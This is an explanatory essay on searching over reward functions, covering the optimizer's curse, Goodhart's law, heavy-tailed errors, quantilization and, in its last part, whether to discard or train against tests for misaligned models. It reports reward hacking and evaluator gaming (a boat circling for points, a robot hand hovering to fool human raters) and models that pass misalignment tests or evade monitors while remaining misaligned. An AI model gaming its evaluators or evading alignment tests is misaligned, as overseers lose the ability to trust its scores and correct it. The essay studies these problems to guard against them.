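# Optimization pressure on the choice of objective: does searching harder for a reward function select ones that exploit the evaluator?

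## What it means to search for an objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Someone has to write the rule that computes the reward, and the first version seldom works. Suppose an engineer wants a simulated two-legged robot to walk. She writes ten candidate rules. One rewards forward speed, another rewards speed and penalizes energy use, another adds a bonus for an upright torso, and so on. She trains a separate robot under each rule, watches the ten videos, and keeps the rule whose robot looks best.

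This process involved two searches, one inside the other. In the *inner optimization*, a learning algorithm adjusted the robot's behaviour during each training run to score well under one fixed rule. In the *outer search*, the engineer looked for the rule itself, judging each rule only by the robot it produced. She could strengthen the outer search by trying a thousand rules, or by having a program write new rules based on how earlier ones scored. It is unclear whether a stronger outer search would produce a better walker or only a robot that looks better on video.

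Her method is the usual one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The practice is jokingly called "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use a language model for the trial and error. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) ran a search very close to the engineer's with human volunteers. In each round, a language model wrote six reward functions, a computer trained a simulated humanoid under each, and a volunteer picked the best and worst of the six videos to guide the next round. In one trial, where the task was to run as fast as possible, the volunteer chose a robot with a hidden task score of 4.520 over the fastest one, which scored 5.937. The two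 robots ran in slightly different directions, and the slower one looked faster on screen.

### Rewards, returns and shaping

A *reward function* assigns a number to each thing the learner might do in each situation. A *policy* is the behaviour a learner has acquired, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Training looks for a policy with a high *discounted return*, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

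G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value; at γ = 0.8, it keeps almost none. Because the learner maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, many small rewards can outweigh a large one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100 after discounting, so a policy that loops to collect these rewards beats one that earns a single reward of 50 and stops.

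The most faithful reward for many tasks is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but a robot learning to walk across a room with that reward has nothing to learn from unless it first gets across by accident. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, and that the choice among them strongly affects how quickly an agent learns it.

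Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. In the standard example, retold by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, designers wanted the boat in the racing game Coast Runners to finish quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. Under that reward, the best policy was to circle and keep hitting the same blocks. A safe form of shaping gives every situation s a "potential" Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward for each move. Over an endless run, these terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(start) remains, which no policy can change, so circling gains nothing from the shaping. Few designers use only this form, and Booth and colleagues describe improvised shaping as typically unsafe, meaning that it is likely to change the best solution to the task.

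### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized the outer search in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drawing on evolution. Play and exploration probably feel good to animals because those behaviours helped their ancestors reproduce, but an animal learns from the feeling, not from how many descendants it has. Their framework likewise separates the reward that drives learning from the *fitness* used to select rewards, and the two need not be similar.

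Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, a system in which a language model writes the rewards, restate the problem as a tuple of four things, and *STRIDE* (2025) applies the same definition to humanoid walking. In slightly simplified notation the tuple is ⟨M, ℛ, A, F⟩. M is the world: the possible situations, the available actions, and the way actions lead from one situation to the next. ℛ is the set of reward functions open to the designer. A is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy A(R) trained in M. F is the *fitness function*, which gives each trained policy a number. The problem is to choose the R in ℛ for which

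E[F(A(R))]

is as large as possible, where E averages over the luck involved in training.

R affects this formula only through the policy it produces, so a reward function gets no credit for being sensible or resembling the task. In a longer treatment, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues call the two levels "nested" searches and keep them strictly apart. Only the learner uses the discount factor γ. In their experiments, fitness is the total amount of food an agent eats in its lifetime, whatever γ it learns with. They also point out that the best reward in ℛ can never do worse on F than a reward equal to the fitness gained at each step, because ℛ includes that reward. It may do better, as when a reward for drinking helps an agent whose fitness counts only meals.

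A human operator can supply F, or the system can determine it automatically. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) allows for both. In the engineer's case, F is her own impression of a video. Whatever supplies these judgments is called the *evaluator*; "fitness function" fits best when the evaluator is a formula or a program. *Search pressure* is how strongly the evaluator's scores drive the choice. It depends on how many candidates the designer tries and how much the early scores influence the later candidates. The engineer tried ten candidates. Yu and colleagues' volunteers judged thirty over five rounds, each building on the last, and Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through 54,000 in one experiment.

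### The missing term

The formula has no term for the engineer's true goal, U, which might be how well the robot would walk around a real building. She optimizes F, her measurement of U, because that is what she has. Widening ℛ can't lower the best F within reach, but U could rise or fall.

An invented example with four candidates shows the difficulty. Suppose the engineer films every robot from its left side and scores each video out of 100.

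| Reward | What it pays for | How the trained robot moves | F (video) | U (true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speed | Lunges forward and falls | 30 | 10 |
| B | Speed, less energy used | Walks slowly and steadily | 60 | 65 |
| C | Speed, less energy used, plus even use of both legs | Walks briskly | 80 | 85 |
| D | Speed, plus an upright torso | Strides with the left leg and drags the right | 90 | 35 |

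If she stops after B, she keeps B. If she goes on to C, she keeps C, which is a better result. If she then tries D, she keeps D. The winner's F rises at every step, from 30 to 60 to 80 to 90, but its U rises from 10 to 65 to 85 and then falls to 35. She would see only F, so the search would look like steady progress.

The dragging leg is a *blind spot*, a difference in behaviour that matters to the true goal but does not lower the evaluator's score. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize it. The video was a good guide from A to C and failed only at D. This failure was not inevitable, since a different fourth reward might have scored 90 on both counts. Mathematics and experiments are needed to work out how often a search finds a reward like D rather than an improvement on C.

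Evaluators with blind spots are easy to find in practice. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024) rejects the fitness functions of an earlier work as "rudimentary" because agents exploited them without learning the intended motions, and replaces them with a score that a human expert tuned by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a clear case from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks with its own scoring formulas. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, 9 passed 75% of the reference score, and the human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The fault was in the formula, not the learning algorithm, since two policies that the researchers scripted by hand, one hopping while facing backward and one rocking in place, earned comparable scores.

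U is a simplification, because real goals are hard to capture in a single set of scores. In the same study, two authors rated videos for whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. People who agree that a robot crossed the room may still disagree about whether it moved naturally, and in such cases part of the gap between F and U comes from disagreement about U.

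### Three failures that look alike

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the red block over. Reward A fails in the same way, because it rewards speed and a lunge is fast. In both cases the policy exploits the reward it is trained on. This failure happens entirely within inner optimization, and the outer search is a reasonable defence against it, since the engineer sees the robot fall over and discards reward A.

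She has no such defence against reward D, because D fails at the level of the outer search. She chose it for its robot's score, which was too favourable because the robot's policy games the evaluator. Yu and colleagues describe a near miss. When they asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human", the most common result was a robot that got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. They expect that an evaluator that checked only for height would have picked this "leg-lift jump". Their volunteer rejected it and chose a robot that was visibly trying to jump with both legs but had not yet left the floor. A few rounds later, that choice had led to a recognizable two-legged jump, which 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred to the best result of a search without feedback. Yu and colleagues did not run the height-only search, but it is plausible that it would have selected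 a different reward.

A reward can also fail by suiting only one learner. Suppose reward C works because the engineer trained with γ = 0.99, and a colleague who retrains with γ = 0.8 gets a robot that stands still. Booth and colleagues call such a reward *overfit*. A learning context is an algorithm together with its settings and its environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to the contexts its designer tried if some other reward r₂ does worse than r₁ in those contexts but better across the wider range of contexts. Their definition scores policies by the true performance metric, so the designer measured the right thing, but under too few conditions. *MLREF* (2026) states that the choice of reward function entirely determines what an agent learns, which is true only if the learner stays the same. Retraining under a few other algorithms will expose an overfit reward. It may well not expose reward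 D, because the next robot can also drag its right leg where the camera can't see it.

All of these can produce a high score for a policy that disappoints the engineer, and people often call the first two *reward hacking*. The difference matters because people usually look for reward hacking by asking whether the policy found a loophole in its reward. Under reward D it found none, since the reward is higher for speed and an upright torso, and the robot is fast and upright. The learner could not see the video score and did not know where the camera stood, and the engineer was not trying to fool herself. Selection by F favoured the bad leg because the policies differed in a way F could not measure.

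A stronger search makes a blind spot worse only when neglecting what the engineer can't see improves what the engineer can see. A robot that stops controlling its right leg may more easily keep its torso still and its left leg swinging smoothly, which the engineer scores. A higher F is then evidence of a dragged leg, and a stronger search is more likely to find one. If dragging a leg had no effect on the video score, the winner would drag its leg about as often as the average candidate, no matter how many candidates were tried.

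A robotic hand that OpenAI trained to grasp objects shows the same structure in a real system. Its reward was a model fitted to people's judgments of video clips. The hand learned to hover in the camera's line of sight so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and people approved. This case is related to the engineer's search but is not an instance of it, because the reward came from fitting a model rather than from picking among finished candidates. Still, the policy did what its reward favored, which was what the evaluators had praised. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* explains that the remedy was to draw thick white lines in the scene as visual cues, which improved what the evaluators could see.

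Reading the winning reward function is not much of a safeguard either, because a good reward need not resemble the evaluator's measure. This was Singh and colleagues' original point, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* supports it. On ten robot-arm tasks, five rounds of search brought the rewards no closer to the benchmark's own reward function, and closeness to it did not predict a policy's score. Someone who inspects reward D will find two sensible terms, both of which the robot satisfies. Somebody has to film from the right to find the leg. That would be a *held-out evaluation*, a test whose results played no part in choosing the reward.

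## How picking the best-scoring objective magnifies an evaluator's errors

In the invented example, the bad reward was the last of four candidates, but it could as easily have come first or not at all. To learn what a search does on average, we can treat each candidate reward as a random draw and work out how good the best-scoring draw tends to be.

### The optimizer's curse

Each trained policy's score is the sum of its true value and an error:

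F = U + X

The error X covers everything that pulls the score away from the true value, such as a lucky training run or a flattering camera angle. Even if X averages zero for every candidate, the winner's score will be too high on average, because a candidate with a positive error is more likely to win. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest illustration, three alternatives are each worth exactly zero, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the chosen alternative is worth zero. With thirty alternatives, the average overestimate grows to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer.

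The optimizer's curse weakens as the alternatives' true values move further apart, because the best alternative is then more likely to be chosen. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traces the mistake to their simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time, but the estimate for the chosen alternative is still too high by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 first reported. At three standard deviations apart, the best alternative is chosen 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07.

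In a search over rewards, the true values vary from one candidate to the next. Suppose U and X are independent and both standard normal. The variances add, so F has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The winner's expected score is therefore √2 · m_N, where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the largest draw reduces to

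m_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The formula gives about 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.97 for N = 400, so the winning scores average 2.50 and 4.20.

U and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected true value is therefore m_N/√2, which is 1.25 at N = 16 and 2.10 at N = 400, and its score overestimates that value by the same amount on average.

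Here, the engineer who tries 400 rewards still ends up with a better robot than the one who tries 16, although she also overestimates its value by more. The true value rises slowly because m_N grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so 25 times as many training runs add only 0.85.

Overrating the winner is a different problem from picking the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two for randomized experiments by comparing the winner's estimate with its own true value and with the best treatment's. In the search over 16 rewards, the winner's estimate of 2.50 is 1.25 above its true value and 0.73 above the best candidate's. The engineer loses the difference, 0.52, by keeping the top scorer instead of the best robot.

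Smith and Winkler start from a prior, a distribution describing how good candidates usually are, and apply Bayes' rule to each score. In this example, the rule halves every score. That corrects the engineer's expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so she keeps the same reward. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50, and the other nine have labels that could be wrong by nearly 20 in either direction. The highest of the noisy labels is 60, but that box holds 45 coins. The engineer faces the same choice when she has tested one reward with ten training runs and another with one.

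Repeated runs help if the errors vary randomly between runs. Averaging four runs per reward cuts the variance of X to a quarter, which raises the winner's true value at N = 16 from 1.25 to 1.58 and shrinks the overestimate to 0.40. If the error comes from the camera's position, all four runs share it and averaging does not reduce it.

### Adding a blind spot

Now suppose that one reward in a hundred produces a policy that the evaluator badly misjudges. These faulty candidates always score 8 but have a true value of −3, while the other 99% behave as before. A score of 8 is more than five and a half standard deviations above the ordinary candidates' mean, so the search almost always selects a faulty candidate if it finds one.

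The chance of turning up at least one in N draws is 1 − 0.99^N. If the search finds none, the winner is worth m_N/√2 on average, as before. If it finds one, the winner is worth −3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

E[U of winner] ≈ 0.99^N · m_N/√2 − 3 · (1 − 0.99^N)

At N = 16 this is 0.851 × 1.25 − 0.149 × 3, or about 0.62. At N = 400 it is 0.018 × 2.10 − 0.982 × 3, or about −2.91.

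| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one faulty candidate | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | True value if there were no blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 9 | 9% | 2.6 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.3 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 33% | 4.7 | 0.03 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 6.4 | −1.25 | 1.77 |
| 400 | 98% | 7.9 | −2.91 | 2.10 |

The true value peaks at nine candidates. With a little over forty, the engineer would do just as well picking a reward at random. She can't detect this decline from her scores, because they keep rising throughout the table.

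The evaluator is the same in every row, and it judges 99 out of 100 candidates well. A test on a few dozen randomly chosen rewards would probably find nothing wrong with it. The search finds the exception because it selects for high scores.

The damage depends on how far the faulty score exceeds what ordinary candidates can reach. If the faulty candidates scored 3 instead of 8, more search would fix the problem. The chance that one of them wins would fall from about 12% at N = 16 to about 0.1% at N = 400, because among 400 candidates, at least one ordinary one almost always scores above 3. So when an evaluator has a blind spot, the effect of a stronger search depends on whether good behaviour can eventually outscore the behaviour that exploits the blind spot.

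The table also assumes that the engineer draws her candidates independently. If she uses early scores to choose later candidates, a single 8 will lead her to try similar ones in the next round, and she may reach the blind spot in fewer trials. Reusing one evaluator this way is a familiar problem in hyperparameter search.

### Four ways for the measure and the goal to part

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure breaks its link to the goal. All four can occur in a search over objectives.

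*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest form to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". These positions are compatible because an engineer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount the winning score, but not to identify which candidates scored well because of error.

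*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The measure may omit something that was negligible in ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently past some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge was built to measure. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an example using a simulated one-legged hopper. Among 3,835 runs steered by people, those with the most forward lean tended to perform better. When Carey trained a learner to maximize forward lean, it leaned forward and fell over. This happened in inner optimization, but an evaluator that scored lean would make the same mistake in choosing a reward. The faulty candidates in the table are also extremal cases. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

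*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose the engineer notices that her best walkers all hold their torsos upright and adds a torso bonus to the next reward. Good balance may have caused both the posture and the walking, in which case rewarding the posture produces stiff robots that walk no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a parallel case for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and optimizing it yields longer answers of the same quality. Manheim and Garrabrant classify choosing among finished candidates as selection, which on their account cannot cause this failure by itself. A designer or program that writes new reward terms by copying features of past winners is intervening.

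*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The engineer's search has no such agent. It would have one if the system proposing rewards had its own stake in which one was chosen, or if a policy could recognize the evaluator and change its behavior in response. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their measured trends might break down once models were capable of it.

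### How large the errors can get

The faulty score of 8 was an assumption. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results about when errors outweigh true value. To study selection, they accept only candidates whose score reaches a threshold t, and then raise t without limit. This resembles keeping the best of an ever larger number of candidates.

The outcome depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If one candidate is worth 0, another is worth 1, and the threshold is 10, the first needs an error above 10 to pass and the second needs one above 9. If errors are standard normal, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so a small difference in true value greatly changes the chance of passing. If large errors instead follow a power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, the better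 candidate is only 37% more likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is only 3% more likely to pass, so the threshold selects almost entirely for huge errors.

The theorem for heavy tails assumes that U and X are independent and that U has a finite mean. It also requires X to be *subexponential*: if X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) must approach 2 as x grows. In other words, when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the tail of U must be sufficiently lighter than the tail of X, so that t^p · P(U > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1. Under these conditions

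E[U | U + X ≥ t] → E[U]

as t grows. The harshest selection ends up no better than a random pick. The companion theorem covers light tails. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and U is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected true value of the accepted candidates grows without bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error and find a weak effect for normal errors. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they find a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores. This fits the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. In simple cases, the expected true value first rises with the score and then falls back towards the average, so past the peak, higher-scoring candidates are worse on average.

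On their own, heavy-tailed errors reduce the winner's value only to average. In the blind-spot table, the winner's value fell to −2.91, far below average, because every candidate with a huge error was also bad. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that error and value are independent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that error is independent of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an informal presentation of the result, advises that with light-tailed independent error "you can go full speed ahead". Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample without independence. True values are standard normal, and the evaluator scores every candidate perfectly unless its true value lies between −1 and 1, where the evaluator makes normal errors with standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet as the score threshold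 rises, nearly all the candidates that pass are mediocre ones with large errors, and the expected true value of those that pass goes to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and reports that dependence changes little when tails are light, but the counterexample shows that this cannot hold for every kind of dependence.

Kwa and colleagues also used real reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's ratings of text, to score tens of thousands of sequences. The distributions of scores were mostly consistent with light tails. On one model, the result for random text was ambiguous, but scores for more realistic text written by a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that optimizing such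 models too hard lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and value are not independent.

The shape of the tail is therefore probably the smaller worry in the engineer's search. Her video score runs from 0 to 100, so no error can exceed 100 and heavy tails in the strict sense are impossible. Reward D still beat reward C on that scale because the dragged leg itself made the video look better.

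### Accuracy at the top of the scale

An evaluator can be wrong about most candidates and still choose well, as long as it is right about the ones it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for a language model trained on an imperfect reward. The result concerns the model's outputs rather than a choice among objectives, but the mathematics of selection is similar.

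They place the outputs of the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1 by true quality. The imperfect reward shuffles the outputs along that scale, so an output of quality q receives the reward f(q). Training pushes the model towards high reward while a penalty, with strength β, holds it near its starting behaviour. The expected true quality after training is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

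where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the output that received reward u. The exponential weight decides the result. At β = 0.2, an output at the top of the reward scale counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as one at the bottom, and a weaker penalty makes the imbalance steeper. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the ranking of the best outputs, performance looked acceptable under light training and collapsed under heavy training. When the reward ranked only the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest, performance quickly approached the best possible.

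Keeping the best of N candidates is lopsided in the same way. With 400 candidates, the winner has a 98% chance of coming from the top 1% of the evaluator's scale. How well the evaluator ranks the lower half makes almost no difference, although most of the candidates in an ordinary accuracy test would fall there.

Evaluators may be least accurate when comparing the best candidates, which are the hardest to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for grading answers and checked how often the rubrics agreed with a judge about which of two answers was better. Agreement was 66.2% for pairs of weaker answers and 40.3% for pairs of stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. When the rubric writer could study four pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that separated them, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 49.2%. In longer training runs, rubrics refined on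 several diverse excellent pairs also delayed the decline in quality. The judge was GPT-4.1, the same model that wrote the rubrics, so these figures measure agreement with that model and are weak evidence of agreement with people.

### What training does to a small change in the reward

A candidate reward function's score and true value are properties of the policy trained on it, though the derivations above treated them as properties of the reward function itself. Training can turn a small change in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

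In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99, the agent chooses between looping forever for a small reward on every step and stopping after a single reward of 50. With a reward of 0.49 per step, looping earns a total of 49, so the best policy stops. Raising the reward to 0.51 brings the total to 51, and the best policy then never stops. An engineer comparing the two reward functions side by side could easily overlook the 0.02 difference that reverses the behaviour.

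Language-model training usually softens this cliff by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal result of such training, which Zhang and colleagues use as their starting point, gives each output y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before training. Suppose a starting model uses some trick in one answer out of a thousand, and β is 0.05. If the reward pays 0.3 more for the trick than for any other answer, training multiplies the odds of the trick by e⁶ ≈ 403, and it appears in 29% of answers. If the reward pays 0.5 more, the multiplier is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and the trick appears in 96%. A modest change in one weight has taken the trick from occasional to nearly universal.

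In the outer search, a candidate reward that is close to a good one is not necessarily good itself. A program that makes only small edits to the current winner may still try very different behaviours, any of which could fall into one of the evaluator's blind spots. But many rewards also share the same best behaviour, so a search over 400 of them might involve only a handful of distinct policies, and would then apply much less search pressure than a search over 400 distinct policies.

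The share of faulty candidates can also depend on how strongly the policies are trained, as Carey's hopper shows. A policy that imitated the human runs with the most forward lean hopped well, but a policy trained to maximize lean fell over. Better learning algorithms could therefore raise the 1% in the table even if the list of rewards and the evaluator stayed the same.

### Picking from the top fraction

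If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, one response is to sample from the high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this approach for choosing actions and called it *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it ignores the score, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches ordinary maximization.

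Its guarantee holds because discarding everything outside the top fraction q can raise the probability of any remaining option by a factor of at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random pick from the base distribution. Picking from the top 10% carries at most ten times the expected harm of a random pick, and from the top 1% at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if we don't know what the harm is or where the evaluator's blind spots are.

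Under this rule, the engineer would pick at random from the 40 best-scoring of the 400 rewards in the table. On average four of the 40 are faulty, so she would keep a faulty one 10% of the time, compared with 98% if she kept the top scorer. The expected true value would be about 0.8 instead of −2.91. If no candidates were faulty, however, the rule would lower the expected true value from 2.10 to about 1.24. She could also have reached 0.70 by trying nine rewards and keeping the top scorer, so quantilization gains little over a short search, and most of her 400 training runs were wasted. Another way to limit selection is to stop at the first reward that clears a pass mark.

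The guarantee also depends on q. At q = 0.01, it allows the 1% base risk to grow a hundredfold, to certainty, so it gives no protection. To choose q well, the engineer needs some idea of how common faulty candidates are, which she can't learn from her evaluator.

The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution, as MIRI stresses. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a search in rounds has a similar weakness. If each round draws its candidates from near the last round's survivors, the base distribution shifts towards high scores. In the worst case, the increases in risk multiply, so two rounds of picking from the top 10% allow a hundredfold increase.

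Carey also finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score may overstate true performance but can understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can understate performance without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either pure imitation of the base distribution or pure maximization gives the best guarantee. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

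Carey tested the idea on three games by giving learners a flawed reward and a set of human runs. In all three, learners that maximized the flawed reward earned a lot of it but did poorly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with imitating all the human runs, imitating the top 1% worked substantially better on the hopper, but quantilizing did somewhat worse on a car-driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey suggests that approximation contributes to such gaps, since the quantilizers learned to imitate imperfectly from a limited sample of runs. All three tests concern the choice of behaviour under a fixed reward. For a choice among reward functions, where each candidate requires a full training run, the base distribution would be whatever rewards the designer or program writes, and its share of faulty candidates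 is usually unknown.

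## Whether selecting among training runs is safer than training against a test

A longer search affects a rule that stops at the first candidate to clear a pass mark very differently from one that keeps the top scorer. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott based an argument on the first rule. He concluded that developers should use tests for *misaligned* AI models, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intended, to throw out finished models, but should not train on those tests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long essay on the same choice, summarizes his argument. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

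Evan Hubinger described this distinction before MacDermott did, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Tools for inspecting a network give its developers a "mulligan", or a free second try. They can examine what a finished model has learned, discard it if it learned the wrong thing, and train another. They could also build the tools into the training objective, but then they might get a model that only looks right on inspection. Hubinger adds that the mulligan helps as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

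### Redrawing compared with training

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, one in ten of which produces an aligned model. An idea could be a new reward function, so the list can represent the candidates in an outer search. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model on each, and stops at the first model that passes. Out of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. By Bayes' rule,

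P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Since 18% of runs pass, the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs on average.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, in the sense that every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) as a misaligned model that passes. Training moves the weights in small steps towards a lower penalty, so it will probably reach the nearby model that passes, which is still misaligned. If every model passes, the developer learns nothing from the test, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%.

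The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) expects that penalizing the bad behaviour developers catch will remove bad behaviour in general. He hypothesizes that training changes what a model is inclined to do faster than what it is able to do.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments by the research group FAR.AI that give some support to both sides. FAR.AI used a lie detector to help label training data for language models. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models could end up lying more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, models lied less than 25% of the time. So MacDermott's pessimism about training looks justified for weak tests but too strong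 for good ones.

### A pass mark and a maximum

Under MacDermott's rule, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many attempts failed before it. The chance of failing k − 1 times and then passing with an aligned model is 0.82^(k−1) × 0.09, and the chance of doing so with a misaligned model is the same. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the chance that the developer ends up with a misaligned model from 9% to 43%, but it raises the chance of an aligned one by the same amount.

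Keeping the highest-scoring model is different because it can favor misaligned models. Suppose the test gives a score out of 100 and the pass mark is 60. Among the models that pass, all the aligned ones and nine-tenths of the misaligned ones score between 60 and 90, with the same spread. The other tenth of the misaligned models that pass, 0.9% of all candidates, score above 95. The test still classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned models correctly.

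| Training runs available | Chance that the first model to pass is aligned | Chance that the highest scorer is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 43% |
| 100 | 50% | 21% |
| 400 | 50% | 1.4% |

With a pass mark, a score of 97 is treated the same as a score of 61, so the rare models above 95 have no advantage. If those rare models were aligned, keeping the highest scorer would be the better rule, and with enough runs it would almost always find an aligned model. The developer can't tell from the scores whether the rare models are aligned.

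The developer has to keep the pass mark fixed. If many models clear 60 and they raise the mark to 95, only misaligned models will pass. The result also depends on the order in which the developer tries candidates. With a pass mark of 75, the engineer with the walking robots would have stopped at reward C and never tried reward D, whose robot drags a leg, but she would have kept D if she had tried it first.

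### Relaxing the assumptions

Training ideas often come from the same people and rest on the same beliefs about how models learn, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is now evidence that nothing on the list works, so a model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after two has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps redrawing will eventually get a pass even if every idea is bad, so over all cases the model that passes is aligned 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

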